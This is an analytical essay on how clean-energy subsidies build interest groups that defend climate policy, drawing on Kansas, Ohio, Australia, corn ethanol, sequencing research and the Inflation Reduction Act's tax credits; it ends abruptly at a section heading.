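Kansas had a much stronger wind industry. Its 2009 law required utilities to reach 20 percent renewable power by 2020, and they met the target six years early. By 2014 the industry's supporters could point to $8 billion of investment, 13,000 jobs and about $16 million a year in rent for farmers and other landowners. Koch Industries, an oil and gas company based in Wichita, the Kansas Chamber of Commerce and the campaign group Americans for Prosperity wanted the mandate repealed. The state Senate voted for repeal by a large margin in 2014, but the House rejected it.

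The opponents changed tactics in 2015 and proposed a 4.33 percent tax on sales of renewable power, the same rate that oil and gas producers paid. A wind industry lobbyist told the Lawrence Journal-World that the tax could have bankrupted wind farms with long-term contracts, and that yearly fights over the mandate were already driving developers to other states (*Some Kansas environmental groups disappointed with clean energy compromise*). The industry agreed to let the mandate become a voluntary goal, and in return the opponents dropped the tax proposal. The bill passed the House 105 to 16 and the Senate 35 to 3 (Magill 2015, *Kansas Takes Air Out of Wind Power Mandate*).

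The threat of a tax may have mattered less than the industry claimed. Dennis Hedke, the legislator who had led the repeal effort, said the threat played a minimal role and that property tax was the main issue, according to Wyandotte Online's *Property tax change part of largely symbolic renewable energy bill*. The bill replaced wind farms' lifetime property tax exemption with a ten-year one for new projects from 2017 onward, while existing wind farms kept their full exemption, according to the Kansas Legislature's *Renewable Energy Standard; Property Tax Exemption; House Sub. for SB 91* (2015).

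In Kansas the first four steps held and the fifth failed. The law paid firms, they invested and organised, and lawmakers took them seriously enough to negotiate. But the companies used their influence to protect their profits, and by 2015 the mandate did little for those profits because utilities had already met it. Environmental groups objected to the deal because they wanted a higher target. It is unclear whether Kansas counts as a defeat. Stokes's doctoral thesis, *Power politics* (2015), listed it among the states that had held off a rollback, while her later book treats it as one where opponents succeeded.

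Ohio and Kansas were also exceptions among states with renewable mandates. State legislators introduced 26 bills to weaken or repeal mandates in 2013 and 14 in 2014, but only Ohio's made a significant change. West Virginia and Kansas weakened or repealed their mandates in 2015, when 29 states still had one. Stokes's cases help explain how these laws are weakened or repealed, but they are weaker evidence of how often it happens.

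Not all utilities behaved like Ohio's. The Breakthrough Institute's *Peering Through "The Fog of Enactment"*, a mostly admiring review, criticises Stokes for casting environmentalists as good and utilities as bad. Net metering, for example, rewards homeowners who can afford solar panels and can raise costs for poorer households, so consumer advocates have sometimes sided with utilities against it. In an interview for Inside Climate News' *How Utility Companies and States Shaped America's Clean Energy Transition*, the researcher Joshua Basseches said that utilities helped to bring in renewable mandates in some states, but acted more like fossil fuel companies where they owned expensive power plants. FirstEnergy fits this pattern, although the plants it most wanted to save were nuclear.

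### Who lobbied Congress on climate change

The new industries had far less money than their opponents in Washington. *The climate lobby* (Brulle, 2018) estimates that organisations spent more than $2 billion, adjusted for inflation, on lobbying Congress about climate change from 2000 to 2016, or 3.9 percent of all federal lobbying spending.

| Sector | Climate lobbying, 2000 to 2016 |
|---|---|
| Electric utilities | $554 million |
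| Fossil fuels | $370 million |
| Transportation | $252 million |
| Smaller categories of organisation, combined | $628 million |

Brulle, a sociologist, also found that the fossil fuel, utility and transportation sectors and general business associations together outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one. Spending rose when a climate law seemed likely to pass. It reached $716 million in the Congress of 2009 and 2010, which debated the Waxman–Markey bill, and fell to $154 million in the Congress of 2015 and 2016.

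These figures are estimates, because lobbyists do not have to report how much they spend on each issue. Brulle searched about 1.9 million records for 12 terms, including "climate change", "carbon", "renewable energy" and "Keystone", the name of an oil pipeline, and found 64,162 reports that contained at least one. If a tenth of a sector's reports in one year contained any of the terms, he counted a tenth of its spending that year as climate lobbying. A report that mentions carbon once therefore counts as much as one that is entirely about carbon.

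Brulle acknowledges that the data also cannot show which side a company was on. Utilities with many gas plants lobbied for climate legislation in 2009 and 2010, while those that relied on coal lobbied against it. Some companies belonged to coalitions on both sides. Brulle's ten-to-one ratio puts a utility that would have profited from Waxman–Markey on the same side as a coal company, which may explain why it seems to contradict Meng and Rode's finding that the bill's expected winners outspent its losers. The ratio is a good measure of how small the renewable energy lobby was, but not of how much money opposed climate policy.

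His count leaves out state lobbying and advertising. Downie and Brulle (2023), in *Big Oil's trade group allies outspent clean energy groups*, looked at trade associations' wider political spending and put the ratio at 27 to one. Downie told DeSmog, a website that investigates opposition to climate policy, that the associations in their study, including those for renewable energy, spent $2.2 billion on advertising and promotion and $729 million on lobbying.

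However, Brulle cites a study of 98 policy disputes in which resources had little consistent effect on the outcome and existing policy had a large advantage. That advantage helps a small industry whose support doesn't expire, but opponents who can afford to seek repeal every year may eventually win. In Kansas the campaign for repeal took four legislative sessions, and in Ohio eight years passed between the first repeal bill and House Bill 6.

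### Australia repeals a carbon price but keeps a renewable target

In July 2012 Australia's Labor government began to charge large emitters A$23 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Tony Abbott, the conservative opposition leader, campaigned against this "carbon tax", won the 2013 election and repealed the tax in July 2014. *Political Strategies to Overcome Climate Policy Obstructionism* (Srivastav and Rafaty, 2022) uses the repeal as an example of how quickly a government can reverse a climate commitment.

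Abbott also wanted to shrink the renewable energy target, which required electricity retailers to buy a growing amount of renewable power. The government proposed cutting the 2020 target for large projects from 41,000 gigawatt-hours a year to about 26,000. Investment in wind and solar farms nearly stopped while the two main parties argued. The renewable industry's association accepted 33,000 to end the uncertainty, and in June 2015 parliament passed that target and left support for rooftop solar panels in place.

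Organised beneficiaries explain part of the difference. The renewable target had created wind developers whose projects depended on it, and more than a million households had solar panels. The carbon price gave few people a benefit that they would lose on repeal. Labor had used much of the revenue for tax cuts and higher pensions, but Abbott promised that households could keep both. Renewable energy companies earned more while coal plants paid for their emissions, but the target mattered more to these companies than the carbon price did.

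But the two policies differed in other ways. Abbott had made the carbon price the centre of his election campaign, while his party had said it would keep the target. The carbon price was new and highly visible. The target dated from 2001, and its cost was a small part of electricity bills. Abbott also lacked a Senate majority and needed the votes of a small party led by Clive Palmer, a mining magnate. Palmer agreed to repeal the carbon price but not to cut the target before the next election, so the government needed Labor's votes for the 2015 cut.

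The Senate twice refused to abolish the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public bank that Labor had created alongside the carbon price, even though the bank had only begun to invest in 2013 and had few clients to defend it. This suggests that the Senate mattered a great deal to which policies survived. The renewable industry probably limited the cut to the renewable target, but the target might have survived in some form without the industry's help.

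### Corn ethanol keeps its market

The five steps worked better for corn ethanol than for wind or solar power. Nebraska farmers lobbied for support during a farm crisis, and oil companies saw the farmers as little threat. In 1978 Congress gave petrol containing at least 10 percent alcohol a tax exemption worth 40 cents per gallon of ethanol. By the end of the 1980s one large grain company, Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), made three-quarters of American corn ethanol.

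Congress extended the exemption repeatedly. In 1989 Robert Dole, a Republican senator from Kansas, blocked debate on a bill about steel imports to get an extension through the Senate. ADM mostly wanted to keep the subsidy for each gallon, while other producers wanted to sell more ethanol. ADM feared that a larger industry would reduce the value of its own market and make the cost to taxpayers more visible. This worry about growth fits Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's model.

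The ethanol producers who wanted growth got their chance when states banned a rival petrol additive that was polluting drinking water. Oil refiners were willing to consider an ethanol mandate if Congress dropped an older rule on the oxygen content of petrol. The resulting Renewable Fuel Standard of 2005 required 7.5 billion gallons of renewable fuel by 2012, less than the market was about to use anyway. Two years later, with oil prices high and both parties competing to reduce imports, Congress raised the requirement to 36 billion gallons by 2022. The tax subsidy had become expensive and looked redundant alongside the mandate, so Congress let it expire at the end of 2011. The mandate still guaranteed the industry a market, and a newer tax credit for clean fuels survived the budget cuts of 2025.

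The effect on the climate is much less certain. Farmers use fertiliser and fuel to grow corn, distilleries burn gas, and higher corn prices can lead farmers to plough up grassland, which releases carbon from the soil. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2010 that ethanol from a new, efficient plant would produce about 21 percent less greenhouse gas than petrol by 2022. In 2022 the geographer Tyler Lark and colleagues estimated that corn ethanol under the mandate produced at least as much greenhouse gas as petrol, and probably at least 24 percent more. Most of the disagreement is about how much land farmers converted because of the mandate, which nobody can observe directly.

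Many of the mandate's supporters cared more about farm incomes and oil imports than about the climate. But Congress included an emissions test in 2007. Fuel from new corn ethanol plants had to have emissions at least 20 percent lower than petrol's, though plants already built or under construction were exempt. The law also set separate targets for fuel from grasses and crop waste, which promised larger cuts in emissions. That fuel had hardly any producers to lobby for it, and regulators repeatedly lowered its targets because companies could not make enough of it.

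## How scholars turned these cases into a strategy, 2013 to 2021

The drafters of Germany's first feed-in law meant to help small hydropower plants, but their law also created a wind lobby. Between 2013 and 2021, political scientists worked out how a government might create such a lobby deliberately. They advised subsidizing clean industries first and charging polluters later, once those industries were strong enough to support the charge. Many economists doubted that the subsidies were worth the money, and researchers have only recently begun to test whether following this order helps.

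### Subsidies first, carbon prices later

The best-known version of this advice is *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015), a short article in *Science* by Jonas Meckling, Nina Kelsey, Eric Biber and John Zysman of the University of California, Berkeley. Biber is the law professor who studied California's ballot measure. Most economists wanted governments to put a price on carbon, through a tax or a market in emission permits. Meckling and his colleagues accepted that this was probably the most efficient tool. But for the reasons Olson gave, they expected well-organised polluters to defeat it or win so many concessions that it did little.

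A feed-in tariff or a renewable mandate gives a few wind and solar firms the money and the motive to support a carbon price that would hurt their fossil fuel competitors. The researchers' slogan for this was "carrots buy sticks". *How to beat the climate crisis?* (2015), the university's announcement of the article, reports that they also preferred policies aimed at particular industries to broad, shallow ones.

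Their main evidence was that about two-thirds of the 54 countries, states and provinces with a carbon price by 2013 had already adopted a feed-in tariff, a renewable mandate or both (Hulac 2015, *Incentives to use more clean energy work best*). Kelsey added that the United States and Australia, where national plans for emissions trading had failed, had not first adopted renewable energy policies as strong as those of California, Denmark or Germany.

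The count shows that this order was common, but it is weak evidence that the subsidies led to the carbon prices, because it leaves out the many places that adopted subsidies and then stopped. Of the 29 American states with a renewable mandate in 2015, only about ten had a carbon price. These were California and a group of north-eastern states that share a permit market for power plants. In addition, feed-in tariffs and mandates spread in the 1990s and early 2000s, and most carbon prices date from 2005 or later, so most places would have followed this order even if neither policy had affected the other.

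Something else may also have caused both the subsidies and the carbon prices. Voters who worry about the climate may want both, and both are easier to adopt where fossil fuel industries are weak. Dolphin, Pollitt and Newbery compared jurisdictions between 1990 and 2012 in *The Political Economy of Carbon Pricing*. They found that jurisdictions with more coal power were less likely to price carbon, and that those that did set lower prices. The 54 cases are also not independent of one another. The European Union's permit market covered 31 countries in 2013, and if the count lists each of them separately, as its total suggests, more than half of the cases came from a single joint decision.

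The remaining third of the cases show that a government can price carbon without subsidising renewable power first. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990 and Sweden in 1991, well before either had a feed-in tariff or a mandate. Kelsey's contrast is also less clear than it looks. Australia had a renewable target from 2001, and more than half of the American states had mandates when the Waxman–Markey bill failed in the Senate. Her argument depends on judging these policies too weak, and that judgement is easier to make in hindsight, after the carbon price has failed.

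*Policy Sequencing Towards Long-Term, Deep Decarbonization* (Peng, 2026) cites a 2022 study that found the same order among the world's largest emitters. That finding makes the pattern more certain but doesn't establish its cause. Better evidence would trace the steps within one place. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017), which the four researchers behind the *Science* article wrote with four others, sets a higher standard of proof. A researcher would have to identify an obstacle to stricter policy, explain how an earlier policy helped to remove it, and show that the stricter policy passed as a result. The eight researchers conceded that this is very hard to do.

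### Binding a hostile successor

The *Science* article said little about what happens if the government changes before the new industry has matured. Aklin and Urpelainen (2013) had already modeled this problem mathematically in *Political Competition, Path Dependence, and the Strategy of Sustainable Energy Transitions*. In their model, "green" governments, which value renewable energy highly, compete for power with "brown" governments, which value it less. Each round of support for renewables strengthens the coalition behind them, which makes the next round easier to win.

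A green government that may lose the next election cannot forbid its successor to repeal a subsidy, but it can use the subsidy to create companies and workers who would make repeal politically difficult. By the same reasoning, a brown government in the model spends less on renewables early on than it would otherwise want to, to avoid creating a constituency that would later constrain it. It does this especially when political competition is strong, according to *Renewables Fight*, PoliSciData's summary of the article. Ohio's freeze and its limits on wind farms fit this prediction, although its legislators may simply have done what their donors wanted.

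This illustration uses invented numbers and is much simpler than Aklin and Urpelainen's model. Suppose repealing a subsidy is worth 10 units to a hostile successor government, because repeal saves money and pleases its supporters. Each unit of wind or solar capacity adds 1 unit of opposition to repeal, and the industry builds 3 units a year. Partisanship can halve the weight of that opposition, for example if the government's voters would never punish it for closing a wind farm.

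| Year | Capacity built so far | Successor's net gain from repeal | Net gain if partisanship halves the opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 12 | −2 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | −5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 18 | −8 | 1 |
| 7 | 21 | −11 | −0.5 |

Repeal stops being worthwhile in year 4, or in year 7 if partisanship halves the opposition's weight. A government with a four-year term could therefore protect its policy in the first case but not in the second. It would do better to build quickly, because at 6 units a year repeal would stop being worthwhile in year 2, or in year 4 with partisanship.

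A bigger industry usually needs more subsidy, which makes repeal more attractive. The table leaves out this drawback of fast growth. If the value of repeal starts at 10 and rises by 1 every year, while the industry again builds 3 units a year, repeal stops being worthwhile in year 6, or in year 21 with partisanship. Spain's solar boom went wrong in roughly this way, because the cost of the payments grew faster than the industry's political strength.

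The example also assumes that the successor must repeal everything or nothing, but it can spare existing plants and end support only for new ones. The owners of existing plants then have much less reason to fight, and companies that have not yet built anything are weak opponents. Kansas did this when it limited the property tax exemption for future wind farms and left existing ones alone. Investors who expect a hostile government in year 2 may also never build the capacity that would have deterred repeal.

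Partisanship need not work against the industry. In *Political competition and renewable energy transitions over long time horizons* (2016), Dumas, Rising and Urpelainen modeled many more elections and used realistic costs for renewable technology. In their model, party ideology had the largest effect on policy when the parties disagreed about how important energy was, and the party that cared less gave way. This may be why the American wind credit was fairly safe in the 1990s, when few Republicans had strong feelings about it. The green side loses this advantage once both parties care a great deal.

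### Removing one obstacle at a time

Meckling, Sterner and Wagner argued in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (2017) that early subsidies help by building interest groups and also by making clean technology cheaper. A carbon price does less harm to households and factories that can switch to cheap solar power, so fewer of them have a reason to oppose it. This benefit can outlast the lobby, since solar panels stayed cheap after German panel makers went bankrupt.

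*Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle et al., 2018) lists four kinds of obstacle: high costs, organised opponents, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will do nothing. An early policy only has to lower the obstacle that blocks progress, as long as it doesn't raise the others. The paper calls it "ratcheting up" when a policy then becomes stricter and "ratcheting out" when it spreads to new sectors or places.

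Germany provides examples of most of these. Energy-intensive companies complained about the surcharge that paid for renewable power, so the government wholly or partly exempted more than 2,100 of them, which together used about a quarter of the country's electricity. The exemptions unfairly raised costs for other customers, but they kept a powerful group from attacking the whole policy. Power companies likewise received free permits when the EU's carbon market opened but later had to buy them at auction, which shows that a government can sometimes take back a concession once it has served its purpose. In 2002, the government also moved responsibility for renewable energy from the economics ministry, which had often sided with the utilities, to the environment ministry.

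The danger is that a temporary policy creates people who want to make it permanent. Pahle and colleagues called this a "bad lock-in", and corn ethanol is a possible example. They also mentioned anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy lobby opposed a stricter carbon price because it would have replaced the subsidies its members depended on. This is nearly the reverse of "carrots buy sticks", and Germany was one of the countries that the *Science* article held up as a leader. Some of the same scholars warned in Biber and Kelsey's research agenda, *The Political Economy of Decarbonization*, that policies meant to build support could be counterproductive.

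Whether the strategy works may depend on how much it costs to win over the marginal opponent. *Inefficient Policies in the Green Transition* (Dodyk, 2024) models a legislature in which each member represents a district with either polluting or clean equipment. Polluting districts hold a majority at the start of the first of two periods. A green government proposes a carbon tax, a subsidy for districts that convert to clean equipment, and an equal payment to every district. It sets the subsidy just high enough for the median district to accept the package and convert. Districts with better prospects for clean technology also convert, so clean districts have a majority by the second period. They favour a full carbon tax because they share the revenue without paying the tax.

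In Dodyk's equations, a polluting district earns 0.50 per period without a carbon tax and (1 − *t*)²/2 with a tax of *t*. Suppose, using invented figures and ignoring the equal payments, that converting would cost the median district 0.20 and that it would earn 0.45 in the second period with clean equipment. If the government charges no tax at first, a district that converts earns 0.50 + 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.75 over the two periods, so it needs a subsidy of 0.25 to match the 1.00 it would earn if nothing changed. If the government also charges a tax of 0.2 in the first period, the district's income in that period falls to 0.32 and it needs a subsidy of 0.43. An early tax therefore raises the subsidy needed to win the district's vote, which is why subsidies come first in the model.

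In the model, the strategy fails if clean technology is poor or conversion is too expensive. Clean districts will not vote for a subsidy that costs more than present and future carbon taxes raise. The strategy can also fail if the government cares too much about emissions. Polluters then expect a very high tax later, and subsidising their conversion becomes too expensive.

Dodyk also found that the risk of a hostile successor can make the first law easier to pass. Firms that expect a change of government are slower to invest, so the subsidy costs less and leaves more money for winning votes. But by Aklin and Urpelainen's logic, slower investment would also leave the law with fewer defenders. A divided country might therefore pass an ambitious subsidy law but struggle to keep it.

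### Owners of coal mines and owners of beach houses

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2020), by Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale, widened the argument to include everyone whose property gains or loses value from climate policy. It described a contest between the owners of two kinds of assets. "Climate-forcing" assets, such as oil fields, coal plants and cattle farms, lose value when governments cut emissions, while "climate-vulnerable" assets, such as coastal houses and fisheries, lose value when governments fail to. Colgan, Green and Hale assumed that owners' political power depends on what their assets are worth. If so, a policy that makes oil fields less valuable also weakens oil companies in later fights over policy, and a year without any policy weakens owners on the coast.

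They called this politics "existential" because some owners could lose everything. In the Polish city of Bełchatów, a coal mine and its power stations employ 8,000 people, and the rest of the city's 60,000 residents depend on them indirectly. Business owners can compromise over a tax that slightly reduces their profits, but closing the mine would threaten the whole city. This helps explain why established fossil fuel companies and their communities fight so hard, and why Spain's solar owners, who lost only part of their income, had no equally strong allies.

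Owners can change sides as the mix of their assets changes. Some carmakers hoped to profit from electric cars, so they began to support climate policies they had once resisted. PG&E and the nuclear power company Exelon left the US Chamber of Commerce over its position on climate change. Kupzok and Nahm attribute most of the recent rise in climate spending to such companies. They argue that the size and influence of carmakers, utilities and heavy industry explain both why spending grew and why it differs between countries. If they are right, a government may gain more by helping old industries convert than by building up new ones.

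The theory also suggests that insurers and large investors should become allies. Colgan and his co-authors quote an insurance executive who thought a world 2°C warmer might be insurable, but one 4°C warmer would not be. In 2017, institutional investors with $22 trillion in assets wrote to the G20 governments in support of the Paris climate agreement. But signing a letter costs very little compared with paying for lobbyists every year. Property insurers usually sell cover for a year at a time, so they can raise their prices or leave a risky area. That gives them less reason to fight for climate policy than the owner of a beach house has.

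The assumption that power follows wealth is doubtful for declining industries. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud expected such industries to lobby hardest, and Ohio's old coal plants won new subsidies in 2019, when cheap gas had taken much of their market. Wind and solar companies also fit poorly into the contest, since they own neither oil fields nor threatened coastline. In a later book, *Existential Politics*, Green added owners of green assets as a separate group and described them as fewer and politically weaker than fossil owners. She therefore proposed using international tax and trade rules to create more of them and constrain fossil owners.

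### The economists' objection

Many economists object that subsidies are an expensive way to cut emissions. A carbon price encourages every method, including using less energy, so companies look for the cheapest. A subsidy rewards only the technologies lawmakers choose, and some of the money goes to projects that would have gone ahead anyway. If a government pays solar projects $60 for each tonne of carbon dioxide they save, and half of those savings would have happened without the subsidy, it spends $120 for each additional tonne. A carbon tax raises money instead. Dodyk cites an estimate that the wind and solar power installed in 2010 cost society €48.3 billion in Europe's six leading countries.

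Subsidies also create rent-seekers, companies that work to obtain and keep public money rather than to make a better product. The new lobby that political scientists see as the purpose of the policy may be, to an economist, its worst side effect. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner listed excessive profits and lock-in among the risks of their own strategy. The usual remedy is to shrink or end the subsidy as the technology matures, but a lobby strong enough to protect a good policy can also block those cuts.

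Kelsey replied that a less efficient policy may lower the total cost in the long run if it builds support and speeds up the process. A cheaper policy cuts few emissions if it does not last and none if it cannot pass. Suppose a carbon price would cut 100 million tonnes a year at $20 a tonne but has a 10 percent chance of passing, while a subsidy would cut 40 million tonnes at $60 a tonne and has a 70 percent chance. On average, the carbon price would cut 10 million tonnes a year and the subsidy 28 million. Actual carbon prices covered only about 13 percent of the world's emissions in 2016, mostly at low rates, according to Pahle and colleagues. By 2018, 47 jurisdictions had some form of carbon price, but the Kleinman Center's *Why Carbon Pricing Falls Short* found that governments consistently failed to set it high enough.

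The American economy may make a carbon price especially hard to pass. In *Laying Green Groundwork*, Driscoll (2025) calculated that household consumption accounted for 55 percent of American economic growth between 2009 and 2019, compared with 3 percent in Germany, which relied on exports. Americans also drive about twice as far as people in other rich democracies and pay about half as much for petrol. A carbon price would therefore raise the cost of much of the consumption that growth depends on. In congressional documents on the 2009 bill, Driscoll found that senators from both parties worried about their constituents' energy bills. He concluded that the government should first help people buy clean cars and heating.

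This reply depends on the odds, which differ from place to place. Sweden's carbon tax has lasted since 1991, so the Swedes would have gained little by waiting for a solar lobby. Subsidies can also be reversed, as Spain's were, and a government can end up having paid for them without getting a lasting policy. A carbon price can win allies too if the government gives away some of the revenue or permits. Meng and Rode suggested this for the Waxman–Markey bill, and it might have been cheaper than building a new industry first.

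### Later tests of the order

Recent events have given the strategy mixed support. Dodyk cites the EU, Germany and Canada as places that began with subsidies and regulations and later adopted serious carbon prices. The EU reformed its permit market in 2018, and since 2022 a permit to emit a tonne has mostly cost more than €80. Germany added a carbon price for heating and transport in 2021. Canada adopted a national carbon price in 2018. In 2025 a new prime minister from the same party dropped the part consumers paid, because it had become so unpopular, but kept the charge on large industrial polluters. Canada's experience suggests that starting with subsidies and regulations does not guarantee that a carbon price will survive.

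*Building Winning Climate Coalitions*, by Trachtman, Inal and Meckling, tested more directly who had pushed climate laws through, using interviews with 32 people involved in climate legislation in Colorado, Illinois and New York. Democrats had won full control of all three state governments in 2018, and all three states passed ambitious climate laws within four years. The interviews showed that environmental groups, both professional and grassroots, had mattered more than clean energy companies, which mostly worked on the clauses that affected their own business. The finding is somewhat surprising because Meckling was the lead author of the *Science* article, which might have led readers to expect a more prominent role for the companies.

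Supporters also had to keep the opposition divided. They won over industrial unions and electric utilities, or at least kept them neutral, by writing benefits for them into the bills. In Illinois, unions and the owner of several nuclear plants wanted subsidies to keep the plants open. The state's largest utility, ComEd, had just admitted to giving jobs and contracts to associates of a powerful legislator, and few lawmakers would talk to its lobbyists. Even so, the bill took more than two years, and its supporters left out measures to reduce gas use in buildings, partly to avoid a fight with gas utilities.

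These findings weaken the claim that subsidised firms themselves get the next law passed, but they are consistent with an indirect effect. Earlier subsidies had helped make wind and solar power cheap, which gave utilities another way to make money and made them easier to win over. The study is limited because Democrats controlled all three states, and environmental groups have the most influence when their allies are in power. A clean energy industry might matter more under a hostile government, the situation Aklin and Urpelainen had in mind.

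Another group tested the economic side of the argument. Luo, Peng and colleagues, in *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, used a computer model of the American energy system to compare starting with subsidies and starting with a carbon price. Meckling was again a co-author. In each case they asked what carbon price the country would need in 2050 to keep total emissions the same. Peng, in *What About Emissions?*, gives results for a path that cuts emissions by 80 percent by 2050:

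| Path | Carbon price needed in 2050, compared with starting with a carbon price |
|---|---|
| Subsidies for 10 years, then a carbon price | 11 percent higher |
| Subsidies for 20 years, then a carbon price | up to 40 percent higher |
| Stop-start subsidies and a late carbon price | 67 percent higher |

Steady subsidies reduced carbon dioxide from the energy system by 32 percent between 2015 and 2030, and stop-start subsidies reduced it by 24 percent. After that, each extra dollar of subsidy reduced emissions less. Delaying a carbon price by ten years would be a modest drawback if the delay made the policy politically possible, but a twenty-year delay would require a much higher price, which might revive the opposition that the subsidies were meant to overcome.

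The model does not include lobbyists or elections, so it cannot show whether subsidies make a carbon price easier to pass. In the model, oil and gas use stayed high in many parts of the economy while the government relied on subsidies, because subsidies made clean energy cheaper without making fossil fuels more expensive. If Colgan and his co-authors are right that power depends on the value of what companies own, fossil fuel companies would still be rich and almost as powerful when the carbon price came up for a vote, though they would face a stronger clean energy lobby.

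## How the Inflation Reduction Act was designed to create its own defenders, 2022 to 2024

The United States tried the subsidies-first strategy on a national scale with the Inflation Reduction Act (IRA), which President Biden signed in August 2022. Most of its climate money was tax credits for companies and households that build, make or buy clean technology. Jane Flegal, who had worked on industrial emissions in Biden's White House, explained the political reasoning in an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. She argued that climate policy would last only if it strengthened the groups that gain from it and weakened the opposition, and she cited the *Science* article by Meckling and his colleagues. In her account, the law supported nuclear power and carbon capture partly because they appeal to rural states.

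The drafters also needed the vote of every Democratic senator, because no Republican voted for the law and Democrats held only 50 of the 100 Senate seats. Joe Manchin, who represented the coal state of West Virginia, had already blocked a larger bill. Including help for carbon capture and coal towns would have been a sensible way to win his vote even if nobody had been thinking about future Congresses.

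### What the credits paid for

Congressional Research Service's *Energy Tax Provisions* (2024) describes the credits as they stood before the repeal fight. These are the main ones, with the amounts for companies that met the law's wage rules:

| Purpose | Who received the credit | Amount | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean power | Owners of new power plants | About 2.75 cents per kilowatt-hour for ten years, or 30 percent of the cost | 2032 or later |
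| Factory output | Makers of solar, wind and battery parts, and of critical minerals | A set amount for each part, or 10 percent for minerals | 2032, except for minerals |
| Vehicles | Buyers | Up to $7,500 for a new car, $4,000 for a used one and $40,000 for a heavy truck | 2032 |
| Rooftop solar | Homeowners | 30 percent of the cost, then less from 2033 | 2034 |
| Nuclear power | Owners of existing reactors | Up to 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, less when power prices are high | 2032 |
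| Carbon capture | Companies that bury carbon dioxide | $85 per tonne, or $180 if they take it from the air | Projects begun by 2032 |
| Hydrogen | Producers | Up to $3 per kilogram for ten years | Projects begun by 2032 |
| Clean fuels | Producers | Up to $1 per gallon, or $1.75 for aviation fuel | 2027 |

Some of the credits reinforced one another. A new car qualified for the $7,500 buyer's credit only if its maker assembled it in North America. Half of the credit depended on where the battery's minerals came from, and the other half on where companies made the battery's parts. These rules created demand for American batteries, and battery factories could also claim the output credit. In Phenomenal World's *Energy and the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), Ted Fertik of the BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, gave the example of a General Motors battery plant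 in Lordstown, Ohio. The local Republican congressman, David Joyce, had no particular record of supporting clean energy, but he called for a softer approach to repeal.

Congress set no ceiling on most of these credits, so anyone who qualified could claim them. Its tax staff estimated at enactment that they would cost $271 billion through 2031. By 2025, according to Fertik, official estimates had reached about $825 billion over ten years, because companies and households were claiming the credits much faster than expected. The higher cost also increased the amount a hostile Congress could save by repealing the law.

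### Features meant to win allies

The old wind credit had expired repeatedly, but the law's main clean power credits would last until at least 2032. After that, they would begin to shrink only once the power sector's emissions had fallen 75 percent below their 2022 level. John Podesta, Biden's adviser on clean energy, said this gave companies more than ten years of certainty. But Democrats had passed the law through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and Republicans could use the same procedure to undo it.

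The wage rules gave construction workers a stake in the law. A developer that paid the prevailing local wage and hired apprentices received five times the basic credit. On a solar farm costing $100 million, the investment credit would rise from $6 million to $30 million. Using enough American steel and components would add $10 million, as would building in an "energy community", such as a place where a coal mine or coal plant had closed. With both bonuses, the developer could recover half its costs. But as Fertik pointed out, the law offered no similar bonus to companies that employed union workers to run a finished factory, and many of the new factories went to southern states where unions are weak.

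Cities, school districts and rural electricity cooperatives pay no income tax, so the law let them claim cash instead of a credit. Most companies could sell their credits to another taxpayer under a rule called transferability. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a firm that owes $4,000 in tax and has earned a $7,000 credit. Using the credit itself would save the firm only $4,000. If it instead sells the credit for $6,000 and pays its tax, it ends up $2,000 better off than if it had used the credit, and the buyer saves $1,000.

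Previously, the outside investors who used developers' credits were mostly large banks, which had to become part-owners of a project for several years. ACORE's *Transferability Enables U.S. Energy Investments & Innovation* (2025), a fact sheet from a renewable energy trade group, argues that these investors mostly want low-risk wind, solar and storage projects from established developers. Transferability therefore mattered most to newer industries such as battery manufacturing and carbon capture. It also had defenders on the right. *Transferable IRA Energy Credits Are Efficiency Enhancing*, from the centre-right American Action Forum, praised it for cutting transaction costs and helping small developers.

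The market for clean energy tax credits grew from $9 billion in 2023 to nearly $30 billion in 2024, according to Latitude Media's *Emerging technologies are dominating the tax credit market*. Another estimate, reported by S&P Global, put the 2024 figure at $40 billion. The market brought retailers, technology companies and family businesses into clean energy finance, but these buyers had little reason to fight for the market. At 2023 prices of 89 to 95 cents on the dollar, a company that bought $10 million of credits saved between $500,000 and $1.1 million, and if the market closed, the company would pay its taxes as before.

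### Where the money went

The best-known figures come from E2, a business group that advocates for clean energy. It counted 334 major new projects in the law's first two years, worth at least $126 billion if companies completed them all. About 60 percent of the projects and 85 percent of the investment were in Republican congressional districts. Floodlight's *GOP gets 85% of the benefit of climate law* reports that E2 found these districts would get 68 percent of the jobs.

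These percentages are based on company announcements, 30 percent of which gave no investment figure. The *US Q4 2024 Update* from Clean Investment Monitor, a joint project of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the research firm Rhodium Group, tracks actual spending and covers many more power plants. It found that Republican districts had received 77 percent of the $289 billion spent between July 2022 and the end of 2024. Republicans held only about half of the seats in the House, so the spending did favor their districts, though a little less than E2's figure suggests.

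Nathan Mariano, a political scientist who studied the law's effects for CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, calls this pattern politically intentional. The law's location bonuses support his view, but no credit depended on how a district voted. Wind and solar farms need cheap rural land, and manufacturers had been moving to the Southeast for decades. Democrats may have hoped for this pattern without having to do much to create it.

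The law did not cause all of this investment. North Carolina's 9th district, represented by the Republican Richard Hudson, topped E2's list largely because of a Toyota battery plant. Toyota told Floodlight that it makes long-term investments "based on the market, not incentive opportunities". If that is true, Toyota had less reason to defend the credits. But companies may understate how much they depend on subsidies, and Fertik said they are reluctant to admit it in public.

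Foreign companies took part in about half of the projects E2 tracked, and South Korean companies announced the most of these. Their American subsidiaries can lobby, but US law bars foreign companies from spending on elections, which limited how some of the largest investors could reward or punish lawmakers.

### Working factories and planned ones

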